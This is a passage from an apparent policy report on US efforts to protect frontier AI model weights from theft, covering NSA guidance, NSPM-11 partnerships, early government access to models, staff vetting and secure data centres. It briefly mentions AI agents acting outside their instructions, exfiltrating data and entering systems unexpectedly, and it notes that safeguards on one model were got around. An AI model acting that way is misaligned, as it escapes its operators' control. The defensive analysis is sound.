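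The lack of deadlines matters more. If the House bill had taken effect on the same day as the law Congress passed, the NSA's final report would have been due in mid-September 2026. Under the Senate's timetable, it would have been due on 18 December. The law Congress passed sets no due date. Congress's intelligence committees can still ask how the work is going, but they would mostly do so in private.

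### What the NSA has published

The Center was publishing advice well before Section 6601. In April 2024 it said that organisations using AI should encrypt their model weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a separate tamper-resistant device, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024). Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems to address changing* reported at the time that the Center planned further guidance on model security and other subjects. A May 2025 paper covered the data that AI systems learn from and use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) says the paper recommended doing sensitive work in isolated areas of a processor, which is also part of RAND's SL4.

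Four publications from 2026 overlap with what Section 6601 asks for, but none seems to be the required guidance:

- In March, the NSA and its foreign partners covered the AI supply chain, including data, models, software, hardware and outside services. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists dangers such as poisoned data, hidden backdoors and malicious code inside a model's weights. The paper advises organisations to quarantine outside data and test it before use. This helps a company keep harmful material out, but does less to stop a thief from taking its own model.
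- In May, the Center covered the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. Jamison (2026), in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*, reports its warning that organisations can't fix the risks one connection at a time.
- In September came the joint warning about distillation, which does not deal with break-ins.
- In October, the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's standards institute issued ten practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing.

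The October practices are the only ones of the four written mainly for frontier developers' own training and testing. They are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and include making sure that agents are contained before they resume work. OpenAI failed to do this before it restarted its hacking tests in July. The NSA (2026) counts an agent moving sensitive data out of a system among the incidents to prepare for, so the advice could help stop theft by a company's own AI, but it is not a plan for keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

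The NSA may have written guidance even though no public document exists. Section 6601 allows it to share the guidance in classified form with companies it selects, and some of them may already have it. Outsiders can't check this, and a smaller developer might not know to ask. The Center's role may also grow, since the House Intelligence Committee says its intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would "codify and expand" it.

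### What guidance can and cannot do

Writing guidance is cheap compared with building a secure data centre, and it doesn't require a new regulator. One document can help many companies, and each can adapt it to its own systems. But Section 6601 sets no penalty for companies that ignore the guidance.

How much that matters depends on why companies' security falls short. A lack of advice did not cause Microsoft's poorly protected test account or Google's failure to search its own logs, and Anthropic has acknowledged its weakness against state hackers. A company that already knows its weaknesses is more likely to be held back by cost, technical difficulty and the harm that tighter security does to research. Guidance does little about any of these, which supports Anne Neuberger's view that the government should require more of the companies.

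The NSA could help most where the companies lack evidence. For example, RAND's experts disagreed about whether soundproof rooms are worth their cost. The NSA may know which methods foreign states have used against similar targets, and could tell companies which protections to pay for first.

The NSA also has the most reason to keep that information secret. If it described an attack publicly, the attackers could learn that it had seen them, and perhaps how. But only people with security clearances can read classified guidance, and many of the engineers who would build the defences have none. The Senate bill offered a reasonable compromise, with detailed unclassified advice and classified briefings for service providers. The NSA could do the same under the present law. It could publish an ordered list of measures and keep the evidence for them classified, though a company asked to spend heavily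 on shielded rooms would have to trust the NSA's judgment that it needs them.

Public guidance would also help people outside the companies. Auditors could check a developer against it, and insurers and large customers could ask whether the developer follows it. The government could also make the guidance binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts. Section 1513 of the same act uses contracts to set security requirements for companies that supply AI to the Department of War.

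## The June 2026 memorandum: security partnerships with willing companies

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered defence and intelligence officials to work directly with AI companies that want help protecting their technology. The order is one paragraph of NSPM-11, a memorandum about how the national security agencies should use AI. It goes further than the guidance Congress had required from the NSA, because it covers practical help such as sharing intelligence and testing a company's defences. The officials had until 3 October to develop these partnerships, but do not appear to have announced any by early December.

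### Earlier promises

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended that defence, intelligence and civilian agencies work with leading developers to protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". This was one of more than 90 recommendations in the plan, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The plan set no deadline for this work and did not describe it in detail.

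President Biden had made a similar promise in his October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25. Like NSPM-11, it dealt mostly with the government's own use of AI. GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI* quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warning that slow deployment could squander America's lead. But Biden also made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority, and told agencies to give developers timely information about hackers and spies.

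NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum. In the new memorandum's public text, Trump tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI technology, but gives no similar instruction about foreign spying on American developers. This could be a real loss, because agencies can only share intelligence that somebody has collected. However, Trump may have put such an instruction in the classified annex, and the agencies can collect this intelligence without a new order.

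### What the officials have to do

Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI, including from distillation. The officials are the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who acts through the AI Security Center.

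The paragraph lists six kinds of help: threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, vetting of staff, joint research, better protection of data centres, and technical support like that given to military suppliers. The partnerships "may include" these, so the officials could meet the deadline without offering all six. The memorandum provides no new money and gives companies no legally enforceable right to assistance.

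The heads of the FBI and CISA do not have this duty. The Commerce Department, whose AI centre had a role in the 2025 plan, is not among the memorandum's recipients. Section 4(c) requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A developer that suspected an employee of spying might therefore have to work with the NSA under the partnership and with the FBI outside it.

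Some of these officials also run agencies that buy AI. Elsewhere in NSPM-11, Trump tells the agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, for example by keeping the ability to switch off a system the military depends on. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year for certain reasons, including sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might therefore keep receiving some warnings, but it could not count on them.

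### How the help would work

Threat intelligence is probably the help that companies would find hardest to replace. Suppose the NSA is watching a foreign hacking group and learns which servers it uses and which software flaw it plans to exploit. Analysts would remove anything that showed how they knew this and pass the rest to the developer. The developer could then block the servers, fix the flaw and search its records for earlier contact with the group. Without the warning, it would have to wait until the hackers touched its systems or a security firm caught them elsewhere.

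A warning has to arrive quickly to be useful, but removing the secret parts takes time and makes it harder for the company to judge how reliable the warning is.

In a red-team exercise, a friendly team plays the attacker. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the teams would attack a company's systems or test its models for dangerous behaviour, but only attacking the systems directly tests protection against theft. In that kind of exercise, the company and the government would agree on limits, and the government's team would use the methods of a particular foreign intelligence service to try to reach a dummy file as large as the real weights. The company's security staff would try to detect the attack. Afterwards, both sides would compare records to find out which steps the staff had missed.

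RAND expects companies to hire commercial testers from SL2 up. Those testers usually don't know the classified methods of foreign services, and few could imitate an operation as large as those SL4 is meant to stop. An exercise like this would also provide some of the evidence that the RAND scale lacks, because it would test whether a set of measures stops an attacker. It could not prove that a company is safe, since a different team might find another way in. The report of a successful exercise would be a guide to breaking into the company, so both sides would have to protect it.

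Agencies could also help with vetting, by checking applicants or employees against government records that private background-check firms cannot see.

The paragraph on joint research covers work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". Likely subjects include the hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND wants at SL4, and ways to tell whether someone tampered with a chip before delivery. Developers have the money and engineers for this, but each would be paying for work that its competitors could also use. The market for equipment that can withstand a leading intelligence service is also small. The national laboratories could test designs against attacks that the manufacturers have never seen. This research could take years, so it would do little to protect the models that companies are training now.

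Data centres need physical as well as digital protection. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that they have become more attractive targets at times of international tension. A company can build fences and hire guards, but US law generally does not let it shoot down or jam a drone, and the company cannot order an electricity supplier to make a substation more secure. Government agencies could warn of planned attacks, inspect sites for weaknesses and arrange a faster response from the authorities. Many developers rent their computers, so the agencies would often have to work with the building's owner too. NSPM-11 separately asks for a plan for high-security computing facilities, but those are for the agencies' own use.

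### What the NSA does for military suppliers

The sixth kind of help has a precedent in the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers free services to companies in the Defense Industrial Base. A company qualifies if it has a contract or subcontract with the Department of War, or access to the department's non-public information.

One service blocks the company's computers from connecting to internet addresses that hackers are known to use, which can stop malicious software from contacting the people who control it. In another service, the NSA scans the company's systems from the internet, as a hacker would, and tells the company which flaws to fix first. The NSA also shares threat intelligence that isn't public, and in 2024 it began offering automated penetration tests, in which software tries to break into the company's network and shows how far it got.

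Hundreds or low thousands of companies have enrolled, according to the NSA's published figures. The Defense Industrial Base has more than 100,000 companies, so the services have reached a few percent of them at most. The NSA has also published counts of the malicious connections it blocked, but these measure how much the filter is used, not how many thefts it prevented. No independent evaluation seems to be public. A fair one would be difficult because companies that volunteer for free security services may already be more careful than the rest.

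The services suit small manufacturers that have no security team. A frontier developer already filters web addresses and scans its systems, or can easily pay someone to do so. The filter would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who sent Google's documents to an ordinary Google account. Some frontier developers have had military contracts and could presumably have signed up before the memorandum. Developers would gain little apart from the intelligence if the new partnerships offered them only this package.

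The package could do more for the developers' smaller suppliers. Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic and the Mixpanel theft both came through suppliers. Section 4(c) isn't limited to companies that train models, so the agencies could offer suppliers the same services. Military suppliers receive help too, but they also have to meet security requirements in their contracts, which the memorandum leaves out.

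### Early access to new models

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order deals with companies giving the government access to models they have not yet released, whereas the partnerships under NSPM-11 bring government help into the companies.

The order told several agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still working on a model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the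 government. They might include companies that run power grids or hospitals, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems before hackers exploit them.

The order counts the 30 days from the date planned for releasing the model to the trusted partners, which could come well before the model goes on general sale. Some news reports instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

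The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out weaknesses in this design. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order's threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so a model dangerous for other reasons might not be covered.

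The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outside checks would make errors less likely, but they would also give more people access to unreleased models.

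### A second place to steal from

When a developer gives the government access to a model, the model needs protection in both organisations. The order therefore requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The insider-risk rules concern the government's own staff and contractors. They could, for example, limit access to a few named testers and require agencies to record everything those testers do. The order does not specify the rules, who would check compliance, or whether agencies must tell a developer about a breach.

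The danger depends mostly on the kind of access. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) lists several possibilities, including using a service the company hosts and installing the model in an environment the government controls. If testers use the company's service, the weights stay where they are. A spy among the testers could still copy answers or describe what the model can do, and a hacker who stole a tester's password could use the model until someone noticed. If the government runs the model on its own computers, it will probably need a copy of the weights, and a thief could then steal the whole model from those computers.

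Information about a model is also worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service expects that officials may ask developers about a model's design, training data and red-team results. It warns that federal systems may come to hold sensitive model details and cyber threat data from many companies, which would make those systems a target. One break-in at an agency could expose several competitors' secrets.

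The NSA has itself lost secrets to insiders and hackers. Harold Martin, a contractor, took home as much as 50 terabytes of material over about two decades and received a nine-year prison sentence in 2019. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools. North Korean hackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. These cases show that even an organisation with clearances and isolated networks can fail to protect its secrets, though the agency has probably tightened its security since.

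The NSA may still protect a model better than its developer does, given that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3. But a well-protected second copy doesn't make the developer's copy any safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 5 percent chance of having a model stolen in a given year, and the NSA has a 1 percent chance of having its copy stolen. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 6 percent. Access that requires a second copy makes theft less likely overall only if the agencies use what they learn to reduce the developer's risk by more than their copy adds.

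Most tests don't require either side to accept that extra risk, because officials could use the developer's computers under supervision and ask for a copy of the model only when they had to run it on a classified network. The government would also be one of several outside users. Government Executive reported in June that Anthropic was giving early access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Their staff may be easier for a foreign intelligence service to recruit than NSA testers, though a partner that only queries the model through Anthropic's service does not hold its weights.

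### What has happened since June

The access scheme has made more visible progress than the partnerships. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported on 24 June that OpenAI, Google and other developers were submitting their latest models for government review and that the White House was urging Meta to join. On 3 August, an official told the press that the administration had finished the voluntary framework under the executive order and would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The official did not describe its contents, and the White House had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

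In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August that members of Congress had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", and that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures.

On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at an event in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models". He said it was talking to companies, especially those with the most advanced systems, about carrying out the executive order. He did not name them or confirm whether any had given the NSA a model before its public release. ExecutiveGov's account leaves it unclear whether the scheme was fully running by then. Earlier that month, the White House had told developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models.

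Kosiba also explained how the NSA planned to obtain and use better AI for its own work. Testing a model's dangers and supplying it to an intelligence agency are separate decisions for a developer, which may agree to only one. If officials combine the two into a single request, some companies may hesitate to ask for security help. The NSA's access to models can depend on politics, and parts of the agency lost access to an Anthropic model in June.

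The 8 September joint warning about Chinese distillation is the best public example of the intelligence sharing that section 4(c) describes. But agencies had published joint warnings about other threats for years, and nothing in this one shows that it came from a new partnership.

The deadline for the partnerships passed on 3 October. The next day, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA was missing from it. Jay Clayton leads the force and, as Director of National Intelligence, is one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, reported that after the force's first meeting in mid-October, Clayton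 said companies and the government needed to be wary of espionage by commercial rivals and foreign states. Clayton referred to the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer, but Frudd mentions no new programme to help companies vet staff or detect spies.

In early December, the NSA also issued advice on stronger encryption after AI developers reported their discoveries about encryption to the government, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes. This shows that the government and the companies can exchange sensitive findings quickly. However, the advice protects government systems, not the companies that made the discoveries. CBS News points out that thieves could also steal new code-breaking methods from the developers, which makes the lack of government help in protecting them more serious.

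On 3 December, members of the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had all signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for internal controls, and aims to have an independent board committee review compliance. These controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which could prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The published commitments don't cover theft by spies or employees.

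The four officials may have met their deadline without an announcement. A company might want to keep a partnership private so that attackers don't learn which defences it is improving, and an agency might classify the whole arrangement. But there is some evidence that help was still falling short in December. That month, Brianna Rosen was calling on the government to give developers classified threat assessments, the first kind of help on the memorandum's list.

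The memorandum set a 3 September deadline for its classified annex, but the White House does not appear to have confirmed that the annex exists. The NSA's threshold for a covered model is classified. Outsiders don't know which developers have joined the access scheme, whether any agency holds a copy of their weights, or what rules that agency's staff must follow. The government has good reasons to keep the tests and its intelligence sources secret. It would reveal much less by publishing the number of companies in partnerships and the kinds of help they receive, as the NSA has done for military suppliers.

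### Britain's arrangement

Britain's security agencies offer much of their help without requiring a defence contract. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises companies on protecting themselves from hackers. Any British organisation can sign up for its free Early Warning service, which alerts members to possible attacks on their networks. In 2023, the NCSC and CISA led work on international guidelines for building AI systems securely. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises on insiders, spies and physical protection. The two British agencies publish joint advice for young technology companies on choosing investors, suppliers and staff.

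Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of a civilian ministry and has voluntary agreements with leading developers, is responsible for testing frontier models. British intelligence services gained access to Anthropic's Mythos through the institute, according to an Axios report cited in The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Developers may find a civilian office easier to deal with than an intelligence agency, although the institute also has to keep what it receives from leaking. It is not public how much help the British agencies give individual developers such as London-based Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot tell whether the British arrangement protects model weights any better than the American one.

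## Government vetting of AI company staff

The June memorandum offers AI companies six kinds of assistance, including help with personnel vetting. The companies already check the people they hire, so the value of this help depends on what the government can find out that an employer can't.

### What an employer can and cannot check

An AI company can confirm an applicant's identity, degrees and previous jobs, search criminal records and read public social media. It can also monitor what employees do on company systems. Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening by mid-2024 because of worries about foreign espionage, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*.

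Company background checks rely on open records and the applicant's honesty. A company can't search intelligence files to see whether a consultant who keeps emailing an applicant works for a foreign spy agency. It can ask about foreign contacts, but someone who lies to an employer mostly risks losing the job, whereas lying on a government clearance form is a crime. The government can also see travel records and bank reports of suspicious payments. It checks such records continuously for clearance holders, so an arrest or unexplained wealth can trigger an alert years after the first investigation.

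State law also makes vetting harder. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must describe the inquiry to the applicant, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. He told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company can't show a suspected spy a counterintelligence report. A government agency could withhold the sensitive details and give the company only a recommendation about access. But an honest employee could then lose a job without learning why, and the company couldn't tell whether the agency had made a mistake.

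The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, show what such checks might find. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has not been convicted. A clearance holder would have had to report such a contact but could have hidden it, and the government would then have needed its own intelligence to find out.

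### How a US security clearance works

A clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. To apply, a person needs either a government agency as a sponsor or a job at a company that does classified work and has its own "facility clearance".

The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on topics such as jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, money and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview former employers, neighbours, friends and family. Some agencies, including the CIA, add a polygraph test. An official then weighs the findings against 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence and debt. Even people who pass are allowed to see only the secrets they need for their work.

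Only US citizens can hold a full US clearance, though an agency can occasionally give a foreigner with rare skills limited access, up to the Secret level. British vetting depends more on how long a person has lived in the country, but employers there also reserve many sensitive posts for British citizens.

More than four million people have US security clearances, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most of the background investigations, reported that Top Secret cases for contractors took 227 days in the last quarter of 2025 and Secret cases took 156. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) notes that these figures cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so some people wait much longer. The government's goal for Top Secret cases is 114 days, according to Homeland Security Newswire's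 *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

The delays have eased in some ways. *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a government progress report, shows that DCSA's backlog fell by 56 percent in 2025, to about 117,000 cases, and that the investigation stage for Top Secret clearances became 50 days shorter. But officials took longer to decide cases after the investigations ended. In September 2026, roughly 250 people whom CISA wanted to hire were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). DCSA says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*), but so far that can apply only to part of the process.

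In recent years, the government has priced a Top Secret investigation at more than $5,000 and a Secret one at a few hundred dollars, and it normally pays for investigations of contractors' staff. DCSA carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal year 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny and GAO's Stark Warnings* (2026). If five AI companies each nominated 200 people, that total would rise by less than 1 percent. The main burden on the companies would be the delay, since scarce engineers would wait seven months to start the work they were hired for.

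### Three proposals for AI companies

In their research agenda, Gekker and colleagues propose adapting government background checks for AI staff with sensitive access. The experts they consulted ranked this measure tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place it among the ten most important.

The strictest version would give full security clearances to the few people who can access the weights. They could then also read classified warnings about foreign hackers. But clearances are meant to protect classified information, and a commercial model's weights usually aren't classified. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that extending the system to such work would need new legal authority. They also expect that companies would need trained security officers to run it, and that many would have to bring in outside specialists.

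A lighter version would use only parts of a clearance investigation, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence. It would not end in a formal clearance, so the government could offer it to non-citizens. Just Security suggests matching the depth of the check to the damage a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign ties. The few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, a review of their finances and continuous vetting.

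For the questions about foreign ties, Just Security points to a provision in the US arms-export rules under which nationality alone does not bar a person from controlled material. An employer can instead look for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents, or business interests there. These ties are a better test than nationality because a foreign intelligence service can use them to pressure citizens too.

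A third possibility is a check on request, in which the company submits a name and an agency searches its existing files. This would be the fastest and cheapest of the three, and the memorandum's wording could cover it. But a clean result would mean only that the agency had no adverse information on file, which is weak reassurance about someone who recently arrived from abroad. A company might place too much confidence in it.

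### The example of nuclear workers

Vetting for nuclear work covers more than loyalty. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program applies to people who work with nuclear weapons or the material used to make them. They need a clearance, and each year a supervisor, a medical team, a manager and a security official review whether they are still fit for the work. They also take random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who sees a worrying change can take someone off sensitive duties immediately.

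Commercial nuclear power plants are a closer comparison for AI companies because their operators are usually private. Under federal rules, an operator checks a worker's identity, job history and finances, arranges a psychological assessment, and has the FBI check the worker's fingerprints against its records. It also trains staff to notice and report unusual behaviour. The worker does not have to be a US citizen. The operator decides whether to approve the worker, while the government sets the standard and supplies records the operator could not get by itself.

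An AI company could copy much of this arrangement, including the option to suspend someone's access during a divorce or debt crisis without accusing them of anything. The yearly reviews might work less well. Plant workers do fairly predictable tasks alongside colleagues, whereas an AI researcher may work from home at odd hours, so a supervisor is less likely to notice a problem. Researchers may also hide stress if they know that reporting it could mean losing access.

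Reliability checks can fail too. In 2014 someone drained the oil from a turbine at Belgium's Doel nuclear plant, forcing a reactor to shut down for months. Investigators suspected an insider but have not publicly identified anyone.

### Does vetting work?

Nobody appears to have measured how much vetting reduces theft or sabotage by insiders. Such crimes are rare, agencies can't randomly skip the checks for half their staff, and they don't learn what the people they rejected would have done. A Defense Department research centre's studies of convicted American spies offer indirect evidence. Most of the spies had no intention of spying when they took their jobs and decided to later, often because of money trouble or resentment, so a check at hiring would have missed them.

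Some people who passed government vetting have still spied or leaked secrets. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied NSA files in 2013. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted secret documents online in 2022 and 2023. Colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need, and some failed to report all they knew. The investigators can also be at fault. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, a company that carried out many of the government's background checks, of passing off at least 665,000 incomplete reviews as finished.

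Vetting may still be useful despite a few famous failures among millions of clearance holders, but those failures show that a company shouldn't relax its other controls for people who have passed. Continuous vetting should catch more of the people who become threats after being cleared, but its results are hard to judge. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that contractors had complained about how DCSA handles the alerts and asked it for more data.

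Vetting also produces false alarms. A 2003 review by the US National Research Council gave an example of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A polygraph test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. An AI company that removed everyone flagged would lose about a sixth of its staff and still employ two spies. A flag is therefore a better reason to investigate someone further than to dismiss them.

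### Staff from abroad

The citizenship rule for clearances is a particular problem for AI companies. Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to research by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Just Security cites. The rule would exclude a smaller share, because some have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. Figures for individual companies aren't public.

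The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* claims that over half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that perhaps as many as 50 percent are unvetted Chinese nationals. The second figure is hard to believe, since together with the first it would leave very few researchers from India, Europe or other foreign countries. The institute, an advocacy group that supports President Trump's policies, sees these employees as a substantial insider threat. The concern has some basis, because China does recruit and pressure people abroad, but employing many Chinese nationals is not evidence that many of them are spies.

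US law limits how companies can screen staff by nationality. Civil-rights law forbids employers to choose staff by national origin, and immigration law generally forbids them to favour citizens over refugees and many permanent residents. Both have exceptions for jobs in which the government imposes a security requirement. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for refusing to hire refugees, a practice the company had justified by citing export rules. The department dropped the case in 2025. An AI company that turned away Chinese-born applicants on its own initiative would therefore take a legal risk. A government standard for specified jobs would reduce that risk, especially if it applied to citizens as well.

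Opponents of exclusion also fear losing talent. The Quincy Institute, a think tank, argued in a March 2026 brief that broad bans by nationality push researchers elsewhere and speed up China's own development. It prefers tight safeguards in clearly defined sensitive areas. Someone who can't work on the best models in California might do so in Beijing and take what they have learned with them. A researcher who loses access to the weights but keeps an otherwise interesting job has much less reason to leave.

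### The June 2026 directive

The US government briefly imposed a rule based on nationality in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

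Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that his stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and other public models could find them too.

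Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted organisations to use Mythos again, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and had promised officials more early access to future models. Users regained access on 1 July.

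The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Lutnick was trying to stop misuse of the models more than theft of their weights, but the order shows that nationality is a poor test of trust. It cut off foreign engineers regardless of their record and would have done nothing about an American who had taken a bribe. It also named only two models, so foreign employees could keep using a more capable one that the company had not yet released, as the America First Policy Institute points out. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's 26 June letter referred to the risk of diversion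 and to suitable safeguards, but there is no public sign that anyone vetted Anthropic's staff in those two weeks.

Officials may revive the idea of a wider ban. Just Security cites a report that they had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June executive order after the industry objected.

### Privacy, politics and fewer people with access

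Vetting files record people's debts, illnesses and affairs, which makes them useful for blackmail. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A foreign intelligence service that stole similar files on AI staff would learn which employees have access to the model weights and how to pressure those employees.

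Government vetting also gives politicians influence over whom a company employs. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, a security firm, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. Krebs resigned within days. If AI engineers needed government approval to do their jobs, a president could put pressure on an AI company in the same way. The government would reduce that danger if it published its criteria, allowed an independent appeal and left the final decision to the company, though officials could still delay a case without giving a reason.

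All these objections are weaker if vetting covers only a small number of posts. RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy the weights, and a company could probably fill 20 posts with people willing to accept close scrutiny. Reducing access also protects a company against people who should have failed vetting but passed. But Gekker and colleagues warn that very strict personnel rules can make a company depend on a few individuals, and reducing access does less to protect know-how than to protect weights.

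Wilkins reported in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI was already restricting sensitive projects to fewer employees in 2025. Yet people familiar with the company told reporters after the October 2026 arrest that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. One of them said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI could reduce access further without a new law or a government file. But Will DePue, who resigned as a researcher there in April, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security".

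## Data centres built to withstand a state attacker

A company can change its staff rules within months, but many of SL5's requirements must be built into chips, wiring and buildings that take years to plan. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published a first draft of these requirements a year later as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft concentrates on the measures a company has to start earliest. It covers research, training data and the models' outputs as well as weights.

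### What SL5 would involve

The network on which a company develops and runs its most capable models would have no connection to the internet. Within it, the machines that can read the weights would sit in smaller closed areas called weight enclaves. A hacker abroad would have no direct way in and would need an insider, a tampered part or an infected file that someone carries inside. Engineers would work much more slowly. They could not download a software package when they needed one, or write and try out code inside an enclave, where only tested and digitally signed programs may run. They would run most experiments outside the enclaves, on machines with few privileges.

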